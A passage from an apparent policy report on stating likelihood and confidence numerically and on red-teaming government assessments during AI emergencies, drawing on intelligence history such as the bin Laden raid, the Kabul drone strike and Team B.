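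In May the agencies issued an update, *NIE 29/1* (1951), which still used the phrase "serious possibility." No attack came, but that doesn't show which board member had been right, since an event with an 80 percent likelihood fails to happen one time in five.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar misunderstanding before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

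Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five grades of likelihood to numbers. "Probable", for example, meant 75 percent, give or take 12 points. Colleagues he called "poets" objected that the chart gave language a false precision, and that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully analysts chose their words. Kent gave up on printing the chart in every estimate.

He also noticed that a reader who is told a terrible outcome is "improbable" may stop worrying about it, even though a 30 percent chance of such an outcome is very important. This problem is worse in AI emergencies, because a danger with a likelihood of only a few percent can justify a pause.

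### The American and British scales

Both governments now assign fixed ranges to their probability words. Directive 203 sets the American ranges. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts, gives the British ranges in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
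| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
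| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales are similar enough to cause mistakes. A danger that analysts put at 40 percent is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. If American testers warned British colleagues that a model was "unlikely" to help an attacker, the British would assume a likelihood of no more than about 35 percent.

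Neither scale is much help with small likelihoods. The lowest British term covers both one chance in 25 and one in a million. "Very unlikely" on the American scale covers 5 to 20 percent. On the illustrative ladder of measures for a $10 billion threat, different likelihoods within that range justify limiting a model to vetted users, pausing it for everyone, or withdrawing it for 18 days, so an official choosing among those measures needs a numerical estimate.

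### Why confidence needs its own sentence

Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An AI warning that muddles the two might read:

"We have moderate confidence that intruders have copied the model's weights."

One reader might take this to mean that theft is about 60 percent likely. Another might think that the analysts are nearly sure of the theft but have only a few sources. A better version gives the likelihood first and then explains how good the evidence is:

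"It is likely (about 70 percent) that intruders have copied the model's weights. We have low confidence in this estimate because we have seen only one night of network records and nobody has examined the server."

The official can use the 70 percent estimate to decide what to do now. The second sentence shows that the estimate could soon change and that somebody should examine the server.

Experienced analysts also confuse likelihood with confidence. Friedman and colleagues give the example of the US agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. Its key judgements used none of the likelihood terms the document defined. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that President Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the NSA had "moderate confidence". A reader cannot tell whether the NSA thought this was less likely or only thought the evidence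 was weaker. According to the National Intelligence University, the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons was among the estimates that used confidence levels without explaining them.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) observe in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define confidence. PHIA has British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. They then explain what causes the remaining doubt and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. In an AI emergency, the complexity and pace of change would often be enough to make the rating low, since a company may change its model within hours.

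### Whether printing the numbers helps

A published scale of probability terms does little good if readers don't look at it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people eight sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), such as one calling more frequent heat waves "very likely", and asked what probability the scientists meant. Some participants could click a link to the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw the numbers in brackets beside the words. Interpretations matched the IPCC's meaning 27 percent of the time with the link and 40 percent with the brackets. Participants opened the link only one time in eight. Budescu's team later found the same advantage for brackets in an experiment in 24 countries.

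The IPCC's scale may have made the task harder because its ranges overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66 percent, including everything that is "very likely". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) therefore ran a similar experiment with Directive 203's ranges, which don't overlap. They gave 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, eight statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats. Agreement with the directive averaged 66 percent when the range appeared in brackets and 32 percent when readers saw only the words. A link to the table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made little difference.

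The researchers measured agreement by how far each reader's range overlapped the official one. For example, if a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 percent, that range overlaps the official range of 5 to 20 percent by 10 points. The two ranges together cover 19 points, so the reader scores 53 percent. This method somewhat unfairly penalises readers who give a narrow range inside the official one. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data with a measure that removes the penalty, and the brackets still helped about as much. Among the four phrases that Wintle and colleagues tested, readers agreed least with the official meaning of "unlikely", which is a problem for anyone warning about a small chance of a large disaster.

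Printing only the numbers may work as well as printing both words and numbers. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 North Americans in *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities*. Participants read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, with the likelihood given in words, as a range of numbers, or as both. They understood the forecast better with numbers than with words alone, and adding words to the numbers didn't help.

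Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly than a recommendation. A writer who thinks a jailbreak has a 25 percent chance of working on other models could write "It is unlikely that the jailbreak will work on other models", which sounds like advice to relax, or "There is some chance that it will", which sounds like advice to act.

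This makes vague words attractive to anyone who wants a particular decision. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people chose their language strategically when they wanted to persuade. A company that thinks its safeguards have a 57 percent chance of holding can, without lying, call success "probable" and let officials imagine a higher figure. An official should therefore ask for a number from everyone with a stake in the decision, including the rival that reported the problem.

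Numbers may also be more likely than words to get a message across accurately and without bias when people retell it, as Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) reported in a conference poster. The evidence is preliminary, but retelling is common in an emergency. Some officials heard about Amazon's findings on Fable 5 by phone, where "a 10 percent chance" is harder to exaggerate than "a real risk".

Most participants were members of the public reading at leisure, and officials who use the scales every week may do better. But Kent's colleagues were experts who had worked on the same document, and they still disagreed by 60 points. Printing a number takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave it out.

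### The estimates before the bin Laden raid

Numbers can also cause confusion when experts give very different ones. In spring 2011, US officials were trying to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the published accounts of their estimates. The leader of the CIA team searching for bin Laden put the likelihood as high as 95 percent. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60 percent. Most people said about 80 percent, but some, including a team told to be sceptical, said 40 or even 30 percent.

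President Barack Obama reportedly complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds of finding bin Laden were about even. He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. A week later, Obama called it "a 55-45 situation" on television (WUSF, 2014).

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker facing such a spread should combine the figures into one. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two urns. One urn has 40 percent red marbles and the other has 80 percent, but you can't tell which is which. Your chance of winning is 60 percent, the average of the two. If you thought the 80 percent figure was twice as credible as the other, your chance would be the weighted average, 67 percent. Any other answer would contradict your view of how credible the two figures are.

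The average of four of the estimates that Obama heard (40, 60, 80 and 95 percent) is 69 percent. It is still 69 percent if the estimates from the sceptical team and the CIA team leader get half weight, on the grounds that the sceptical team's instructions may have pushed its figure down and the leader may have been too invested in the search. Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama probably gave the low estimates too much influence or fell back on 50–50, as people often do when a question seems complicated.

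They also warn against adjusting a likelihood to be cautious. An analyst who believes that a catastrophe is 5 percent likely might report 20 percent because the consequences would be terrible. The official will already weigh the size of the harm when choosing a measure, so the adjustment counts the harm twice.

Averaging works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start by thinking that a country is 5 percent likely to attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 percent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 percent. The average is 35 percent, but an analyst who knew both facts should give a much higher estimate, about 84 percent if the facts are independent signs of an attack. In an AI emergency, the developer may have the logs while an intelligence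 agency has an intercepted message, so they need to share the evidence before anyone averages their estimates.

John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes this reading. It argues that Obama did not mean that the odds were even, and emphasises that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Obama himself complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". The complaint was fair, because he couldn't learn from a list of percentages why his advisers disagreed or whether waiting would help. But even without settling on a figure, he had to judge whether the raid was worth the risk. If he thought it worthwhile at any likelihood above 30 percent, for example, he did not have to decide whether the likelihood was closer to 60 or 95 percent.

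### How far the estimate might move

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report both a likelihood and its "responsiveness", which is how much the estimate might change within a set period as new information arrives. They illustrate this with three invented situations, each starting from a 70 percent likelihood that bin Laden is in the compound.

| Information expected within a month | Where the estimate might end up |
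|---|---|
| Nothing new | Equally likely to be 60, 70 or 80 percent |
| Minor evidence | 75 percent chance of rising to 80, 20 percent chance of falling to 50, and 5 percent chance of falling to zero |
| Possibly decisive evidence | 35 percent chance of rising to 100, 15 percent chance of falling to zero, and 50 percent chance of staying at 70 |

Waiting is much more useful in the last case, because there is an even chance of settling the question within the month. In the first case the president might as well decide at once, particularly since bin Laden could notice the surveillance and leave. The president could not learn whether waiting would help from an ordinary confidence rating, because analysts may have low confidence in an estimate that nothing can improve, for instance when a company has already deleted the relevant logs.

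Forecasts of how an estimate will change must average out to the present estimate, as all three do here. Officials can easily use this rule to catch muddled thinking. If an adviser says a danger is 20 percent likely but tonight's test will almost certainly raise the figure to 50 percent, the adviser already believes the danger is more than 20 percent likely.

### How accurate are numerical forecasts?

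The usual objection to stating likelihood in numbers is that they look more exact than the evidence behind them. PHIA says it uses words for this reason, since most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data. The objection would be very strong if analysts' numbers bore little relation to what happened.

In one Canadian intelligence unit, the probabilities analysts gave were closely related to what happened. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached numerical probabilities to forecasts in internal drafts, but the finished reports left them out. Experts from outside the unit checked the outcomes.

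In 94 percent of cases, the forecasts gave a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that did not. Judging from how often the events occurred, always giving the same answer would have been right only about 60 percent of the time. The probabilities explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

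The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence. About 90 percent would have been more accurate when they said 75 percent, and about 10 percent when they said 25 percent. They were more underconfident on difficult and important questions. Adjusting their numbers afterwards cut the average gap between forecasts and outcomes from about 13 to about 5 percentage points. Another agency would need to check its own record before using the same adjustment, because its analysts may be overconfident.

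Forecasts made in an AI emergency may be less accurate. Some of the forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied were fairly easy, such as that two countries would not start a war within six months. The analysts knew their regions well and managers reviewed their work, whereas an official assessing a new jailbreak has a few hours and almost no history of similar cases. Mandel and Barnes also had to exclude about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, mostly because the wording was too vague to tell whether the event had happened, although a check suggested that including them would not have changed the results much.

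Friedman and colleagues tested the false-precision objection more directly. They took 888,328 forecasts about world politics that volunteers made between 2011 and 2015, replaced each number with the middle of a broader range, and measured how much less accurate the forecasts became. If the exact numbers had been meaningless, rounding them would not have reduced accuracy. They measured error by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a 60 percent forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

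| Forecasts rounded to | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase, "superforecasters" |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven ranges | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three ranges, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two ranges, like "we assess" with no likelihood | 31.4% | 562% |

Superforecasters were the top 2 percent of participants each year. Their percentages are huge partly because their original errors were so small.

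Exact numbers contain more information than the directive's seven ranges, but for most people the ranges keep nearly all of it. The serious losses come from giving a confidence level instead of a likelihood, or from writing "we assess" with no likelihood. The calculated loss of 0.7 percent from using words assumes that readers turn each word back into the middle of the correct range, but Wintle and colleagues found that many don't. In practice, the loss is probably considerably larger.

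The evidence is weakest for small probabilities, which matter most here. For forecasts below about 14 percent, rounding to seven equal ranges increased the average error by 3.4 percent but slightly improved the result on the typical question. Superforecasters lost a great deal of accuracy from this rounding. Some people can therefore tell a 2 percent danger from a 6 percent one, but an official shouldn't assume that an ordinary adviser can, even if the choice between two measures depends on it. The tournament also covered only future events, typically a couple of months away, not questions such as whether a theft has already happened.

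An agency can find out which of its advisers forecast well if they use numbers instead of phrases like "serious concern". In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 forecasters who predicted 199 events over two years, and found that their skill was surprisingly consistent. If CAISI's staff recorded a numerical forecast before each model test, such as how many hours it would take to find a jailbreak, the agency would know whose estimates to trust in an emergency.

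An official should ask for a number, treat it as approximate, and ask separately about the evidence. An adviser who insists that no number is possible can still give a range, such as "between 1 and 20 percent", which is more honest than a single figure and far more useful than "possible".

### A model statement for an AI emergency

In public, the two sides in the June dispute used phrases such as "proof", "unacceptable risk" and "extraordinarily strong" safeguards. None of these gives a likelihood or a level of confidence, though the unpublished NSA and CAISI reviews may include both.

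METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was better, although METR is not a government body. The report gave a figure for how complete its transcripts were, and separately explained METR's doubts about the AI model that helped read them.

The statement below is about the invented report, discussed earlier, of a jailbreak that produces attack code for water pumps. In this example, the ministry has finished its own tests but is still waiting for the developer's logs.

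| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Unless the developer blocks this technique, somebody will use it to take control of a working water pump within the next seven days. |
| Likelihood | Very unlikely (about 8 percent). This is the average of four analysts' private estimates. |
| Confidence | Low. We know that the attack works, but we have little evidence about who else has the prompt. |
| Sources | The security firm's full report; our own test on a disconnected pump, which succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts; and a comparison with public models, none of which could write the attack. The firm sells a product that blocks such attacks. Two other companies phoned us, but neither had run the prompt. |
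| Main assumption | Only the firm, the developer and our testers have the prompt. If somebody else has it, the likelihood is about 50 percent. |
| What would change the judgement | The developer's logs, due at 6 p.m. There is about a 10 percent chance that they will show another user, which would raise our estimate to 50 percent. Otherwise it will fall to about 3 percent. |
| Dissent | One analyst puts the likelihood at 17 percent, because the firm may have shown the prompt to customers. The other three put it at 5 percent. |

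The claim names an event and a deadline so that reviewers can later check whether it came true. They could not score a claim such as "The jailbreak threatens critical infrastructure." The likelihood appears in words and numbers, mainly for officials who are used to the scale, and the confidence level has its own sentence.

The assumption has a separate line because the estimate depends heavily on it. Under PHIA's common analytical standards, analysts should understand what follows if an assumption is wrong. If this one is wrong, the likelihood would be about six times as high. The likelihoods after the two possible results from the logs, weighted by the chance of each result, average to the present 8 percent, as they should (10 percent of 50, plus 90 percent of about 3.3).

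The dissent includes a reason as well as a number, so the official can act on it. One phone call to ask the firm which customers have seen the prompt might settle the disagreement before the logs arrive.

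## Having the assessment challenged before action

In the water-pump example, the ministry's statement recorded one analyst's dissent, but all four analysts had worked from the same documents and could easily have shared a mistake. Red-teaming an assessment means having people outside the drafting team attack its evidence and reasoning. (Red-teaming a model means attacking the model to find its weaknesses.) An official who wants the assessment challenged before signing an order can use a devil's advocate, a separate team, a premortem or a hearing for the developer.

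### How each challenge works

A devil's advocate argues against the assessment regardless of their own view. The advocate offers another reading of each of the draft's main claims in turn, looking for innocent explanations if the draft is alarming and dangerous ones if it is reassuring. One person can do this in the meeting where officials discuss the draft.

A separate team receives the original evidence, preferably without the first team's conclusion, and writes its own assessment. The official then asks both teams to explain their differences. This takes longer, but it can expose a misreading that the whole first team has accepted, such as the NSA's faulty translation in the Gulf of Tonkin case.

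In a premortem, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. In the procedure Sookocheff describes in *The Premortem*, the leader waits until just before the group commits itself, then asks people who know the plan to imagine that a year has passed and the result was a disaster. They spend five to ten minutes writing a brief history of that disaster. For an AI emergency, the group should write two histories, one in which the government halted a harmless model and one in which it left a dangerous model running.

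In a hearing, the official sends the developer the evidence and specific questions, and considers the reply before deciding. The developer knows its own safeguards and holds the logs, so it can correct errors that nobody else would notice. It also has the most to lose from an order.

### The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, where the United States was evacuating people after the Taliban takeover. General Frank McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing that in 36 hours after the bombing, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them conflicting (U.S. Central Command, 2021). According to several reports, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla in an attack.

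At 8:52 a.m. on 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts associated with ISIS-K. American drones followed it for eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid group and spent the day collecting his employer's laptop, driving colleagues around and loading water containers to take home. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) uses 66 pages of the military's investigation to show how analysts interpreted these errands. They decided a package contained explosives because of its size and because someone had loaded it carefully. They thought Ahmadi's "erratic route" was meant to avoid cameras. When a man shut a gate behind the car, an official took the man for another plotter.

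At 4:53 p.m. a missile hit the car in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. It killed three men and seven children, none of whom posed a threat.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath for a classified review. Its public summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), lists the causes as errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Said found no violation of the law. McKenzie said that the team had reached "reasonable certainty", the standard for this kind of strike. In Said's and McKenzie's view, then, the team had met the legal standard even though its assessment was completely wrong.

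A hypothetical calculation shows how confirmation bias can build up over eight hours. Suppose analysts start with a 5 percent probability that a car is carrying a bomb, and then see five suspicious acts. If they treat each act as twice as likely from an attacker as from anyone else, the probability rises to about 63 percent. If each act is really only 1.1 times as likely from an attacker, it rises to about 8 percent. Watching for longer makes the problem worse, because analysts see more ordinary acts they can misread. Officials who spend a night reading an AI agent's logs expecting an attack could misread routine network connections in the same way.

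Said recommended putting a red team in the strike cell, the group that directs such strikes. In *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, Baldor quotes him explaining that somebody should have pointed out that the activity "could also be very benign". The recommendation was sensible, but it is hard to know whether a red team would have prevented the strike. According to an official familiar with the review, Said thought that better communication might have raised more doubts without changing the outcome. Shortly before the strike, new intelligence indicated that the attack would not come until the next day, but officials were afraid of losing the car. Video from a CIA drone also showed children moments before impact, but a critic in the strike cell could have raised this only with access to that video.

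The danger to the airport was real, and the next day attackers fired rockets at it from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound where the surveillance had begun. McKenzie said limited resources had kept his forces from tracking anyone else as closely as Ahmadi. A good critic might therefore have helped with both kinds of error by asking whether this was the right white Toyota and which others deserved attention.

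### Outside teams can be biased too

In 1976, the Director of Central Intelligence ran an experiment in competitive analysis for a presidential advisory board. A panel of outsiders known as Team B wrote an alternative assessment of the Soviet Union's strategic aims. Team B accused the intelligence agencies of underestimating Soviet ambitions, partly because they looked at each weapons programme in isolation. But the Soviet Union turned out to be weaker than Team B believed.

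The choice of members made that error more likely. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes a critic who complained that everyone on the panel had made a career of "viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". If such a panel would sound the alarm 95 percent of the time when a threat is real and 90 percent of the time when it isn't, its alarm is almost worthless as evidence. A reassuring verdict would be more informative, because the panel would be twice as likely to give one when the threat isn't real as when it is.

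Team B's criticism of method still had merit. An internal CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the team's charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". But it found the team's central theme "close to the mark" because the agencies had put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified persist today. Three senators added separate views to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the exercise, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). An official should take a biased team's specific criticisms seriously but give its overall verdict little weight.

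The same advice applies to teams that lean towards doubt. Before the bin Laden raid, for example, one team was told to be sceptical, which may have lowered its estimate.

Israel's permanent devil's-advocate office, created after the 1973 war, is already in place when a crisis begins. But colleagues expect it to object and can learn to discount what it writes. Hamas's attack from Gaza on 7 October 2023 took Israel by surprise again. That failure shows that such an office is not enough, though we cannot tell from it how many smaller mistakes the office has prevented.

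### Experiments on dissent and premortems

Assigned critics seem to be less useful than people who actually disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this with a case about how much compensation to award. According to Spirituality & Health (2018), each participant exchanged written arguments with what appeared to be three other people, but the experimenters had programmed their messages. Two of the three agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some groups the third argued for high compensation, and was presented either as sincere or as playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in their effect could come only from whether the participant believed the dissenter was sincere.

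Participants who faced an assigned advocate tended to think of more reasons for their original view, while those who faced a sincere dissenter thought more broadly. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a follow-up experiment on the quantity and quality of the solutions that groups proposed. It compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who really held the assigned view and one who was known to disagree with it. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of the three.

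Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She also says one dissenter can free others to speak, even if the dissenter is wrong. This would matter a great deal in cases like the Gulf of Tonkin, where several officials kept their doubts to themselves. But the experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether groups judged a threat correctly.

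An assigned critic may still be better than other formal methods. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people develop and debate two opposing plans. The devil's-advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. Untested assumptions contributed to all four of the historical failures from 1964 to 2002, so better assumptions could be worth some delay.

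*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) reports the main experiment on premortems. As Collins summarises it in *The premortem*, 178 students each used one of five approaches to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

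Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The Canadian intelligence analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied were underconfident, so a premortem that made them even less confident could have made their forecasts worse. An official should therefore use a premortem to find flaws in a plan, and change the estimated likelihood only if the premortem turns up a reason to do so.

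A premortem is at least quick enough for urgent work. Peabody's *Improving Planning* (2017), a master's thesis, tested the method with 52 Army cadets working in teams on six time-limited field exercises. Half the exercises used a premortem and half used the Army's standard way of evaluating a plan.

AI systems could criticise a draft even faster, but there is little evidence about how well they would do it. The nearest military example is a prototype assistant for checking information about civilians in a war zone. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, says in its *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) that the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate this information by 97 percent during an Army exercise. The report gives no figure for accuracy, and validating information is easier than attacking an argument. AI systems can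 also make mistakes that people overlook. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the AI model reading the transcripts made errors that the investigators missed for some time. An official could ask an AI system for twenty objections and have a person check the best three. The system should not run on the model under suspicion or a closely related one.

### The developer's right to be heard

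Anthropic spoke to officials before the June order but had little chance to make its case. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that, on a call with officials, Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. The government imposed the controls shortly afterwards. A company that has not seen the details of an accusation can only give a general defence that officials will have heard before, such as that its safeguards are strong.

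The same conversation would have been more useful if officials had sent Anthropic Amazon's examples and asked whether weaker models could produce the same results, what happened when somebody tried the technique on harder code, and how many accounts had used it. If Moussouris is right that Amazon tested the technique only on known and planted flaws, officials could have learned this at a hearing before the order. They would still have had to check the answers, because Anthropic had a strong incentive to choose favourable ones.

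Officials also need to separate what a developer says from how it behaves. The administration cited Anthropic's attitude in defending the June order. A company's attitude matters when officials decide whether a voluntary fix will work, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous a jailbreak is, because a company that knows the jailbreak is harmless may resist as stubbornly as a reckless one.

A developer can comply with a request while objecting to it. Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no real jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down when the government asked. Officials could make this easier by offering a short voluntary pause with a set time for the company to present its case. Anthropic would have had more reason to agree to a six-hour pause than to an open-ended withdrawal.

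Someone should write down what each side says and when. The accounts of 12 June differ even on when the 90 minutes began, which a one-page record could have settled. The source at Anthropic counted from the 1 p.m. call, while The Decoder reports that the company had 90 minutes from when the letter arrived at about 5:20.

In a few cases, hearing from the company first would be dangerous. If an employee may be stealing a model's weights, an email to the whole company could prompt that employee to finish the theft or destroy evidence. Officials could instead contact one senior security officer whom they have no reason to suspect. If even that is too risky, they should hear from the company as soon as the evidence is safe.

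### Who could challenge an AI assessment at short notice

| Challenger | What it could offer | Conflict of interest | Secrecy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Testers who already know frontier models | It belongs to the department that issued the June order | Its results may never leave the government |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Long experience of attacking safeguards | It may defend its own earlier tests, and an order could cut off British users | It may need US permission to see intelligence or use the model |
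| Cleared outside experts | No part in writing the assessment | Many work for AI companies or hope to | Few people have both the skills and a security clearance |
| Rival laboratories | Strong testers, and other models for comparison | They gain customers if the model goes offline | They would learn a working jailbreak |

In the United States, CAISI is the obvious first choice to challenge an assessment because it can start quickly. But its staff answer to the Commerce Secretary, who might already favour the assessment they are criticising. CAISI also depends partly on the developers. In June, Anthropic promised to set aside significant computing power for government testing and to have its technical staff work alongside the government's evaluators. This should improve the tests, but it gives CAISI a reason to stay on good terms with the company. CAISI's head should therefore be able to send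 a dissent directly to whoever makes the final decision.

AISI is more independent of American politics, but the June order covered all foreign nationals, so AISI's British testers could not simply have rerun Amazon's prompts that evening. Future orders should exempt named testing bodies from the start.

Choosing reviewers from among outside experts and rival laboratories requires more care. If the government and several developers agreed on a list of reviewers in advance, disputes like the one over Moussouris would be less likely. Officials could exclude anyone the accused company or its rivals had recently paid, then pick a reviewer at random from the rest.

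A rival's conflict of interest can make its answer more convincing. Suppose officials ask OpenAI to try Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5. OpenAI would benefit from reporting that its model can't produce the attack, because Fable would look uniquely dangerous. If it reports that GPT-5.5 can produce the attack, officials should give that answer more weight because it reflects badly on OpenAI's own product. To limit leaks, officials could send OpenAI only the coding tasks and withhold the prompts that get past Fable's safeguards.

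### Delay, leaks, ritual dissent and ignored critics

A short challenge can be worth the delay even when a threat is urgent, though the most common objection is that there is no time. In the earlier example, a real threat would do $5 billion of avertable harm over three days, or about $35 million every half hour. If the threat is 10 percent likely, a half-hour challenge costs $3.5 million on average. That is worthwhile if the challenge has more than a 3.5 percent chance of preventing a needless $100 million pause. Staff can also draft the order while the critics work. The analysts in Kabul watched the car for eight hours, long enough for somebody to question what they were seeing.

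That calculation assumes that critics never talk an official out of a necessary order. Imagine 100 alarms, each with a 10 percent chance of being real. If critics persuade officials to cancel pauses for 20 of the 90 false alarms, they save $2 billion. If they also get the pause cancelled for just one of the ten real threats, that causes a net loss of $4.9 billion, which is more than they saved. When the evidence is still uncertain, critics should usually argue for a narrower or shorter measure before arguing for none. They should also challenge decisions not to act.

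Leaks are a serious worry when the evidence includes a working jailbreak or an intelligence source. The simplest precaution is to use only two or three critics, preferably people who already have access to the material, and to have them read it in a secure room. A critic who is checking the reasoning often doesn't need to see the jailbreak prompt. But a mistake is more likely to go unnoticed when fewer people see the evidence.

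Nemeth's experiments support the complaint that assigned dissent turns into a ritual. Officials can reduce this problem by finding someone who actually disagrees. If advisers privately write down their probability estimates before the meeting, as they should anyway, the official can ask whoever's estimate is furthest from the average to lead the challenge. If nobody disagrees, a devil's advocate is still useful, mainly to check the assumptions.

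The hardest problem is that officials can listen to critics and then ignore them, or later abolish their jobs. The Pentagon's record after Kabul shows how easily this happens. In 2022, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* called for red teams to help prevent mistaken identifications. The department reopened a red-teaming school and placed red-team staff at its major commands, according to the Stimson Center's *Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)*. Central Command added red-team analysts to the targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, the US air campaign against the Houthis in Yemen.

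In 2025, the department changed its priorities, and the centre that supported this work shrank from about 40 people to 9. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of September 2025, and warned that the department might not comply with a policy on civilian harm that federal law requires. A law creating a challenge office for AI emergencies could protect it better by guaranteeing its budget and requiring officials to consult it, but officials could still ignore its advice.

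### Answering the strongest challenge in writing

The decision-maker should have to answer the strongest challenge in writing before signing an order. The critics should choose that challenge, because an official would be tempted to pick an easy one. The answer can be short, but it has to address the point with a fact, a test result or an admission that nobody knows, so a statement such as "We considered all views" would not be enough.

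The table shows what an answer might have looked like on 12 June. The wording is invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strongest challenge | Weaker public models may be able to produce everything in Amazon's report. If so, halting Fable would prevent almost no harm. |
| Answer | We do not know. Anthropic says they can, and we have no independent test. |
| Effect on the decision | We will ask for a 24-hour pause for users who are not vetted, instead of an open-ended halt for everyone. |
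| What happens next | CAISI will run Amazon's examples on two weaker models tonight. If both succeed, the pause ends. |

Having to write the second line might by itself have changed the decision, because it is uncomfortable to sign a sweeping order directly beneath the words "we do not know". The Iraq estimate recorded the dissent over the aluminium tubes, but nobody had to explain in the same document why the centrifuge specialists were wrong.

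Officials may respond by writing defensively and having lawyers edit every sentence. Limiting the answer to 150 words would help, as would keeping it confidential for a fixed period so that officials can admit doubt. The rule should also apply when an official decides to leave a model running, in which case the written answer should address the best argument for stopping it.

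## Fitting the checks into ninety minutes, a day and two weeks

Ninety minutes is too little time to rerun an incident, compare rival models and hear a developer's full reply. An official has to postpone some checks, so the first order should do little harm if those checks later show it was a mistake. The alarm below and all its numbers are invented.

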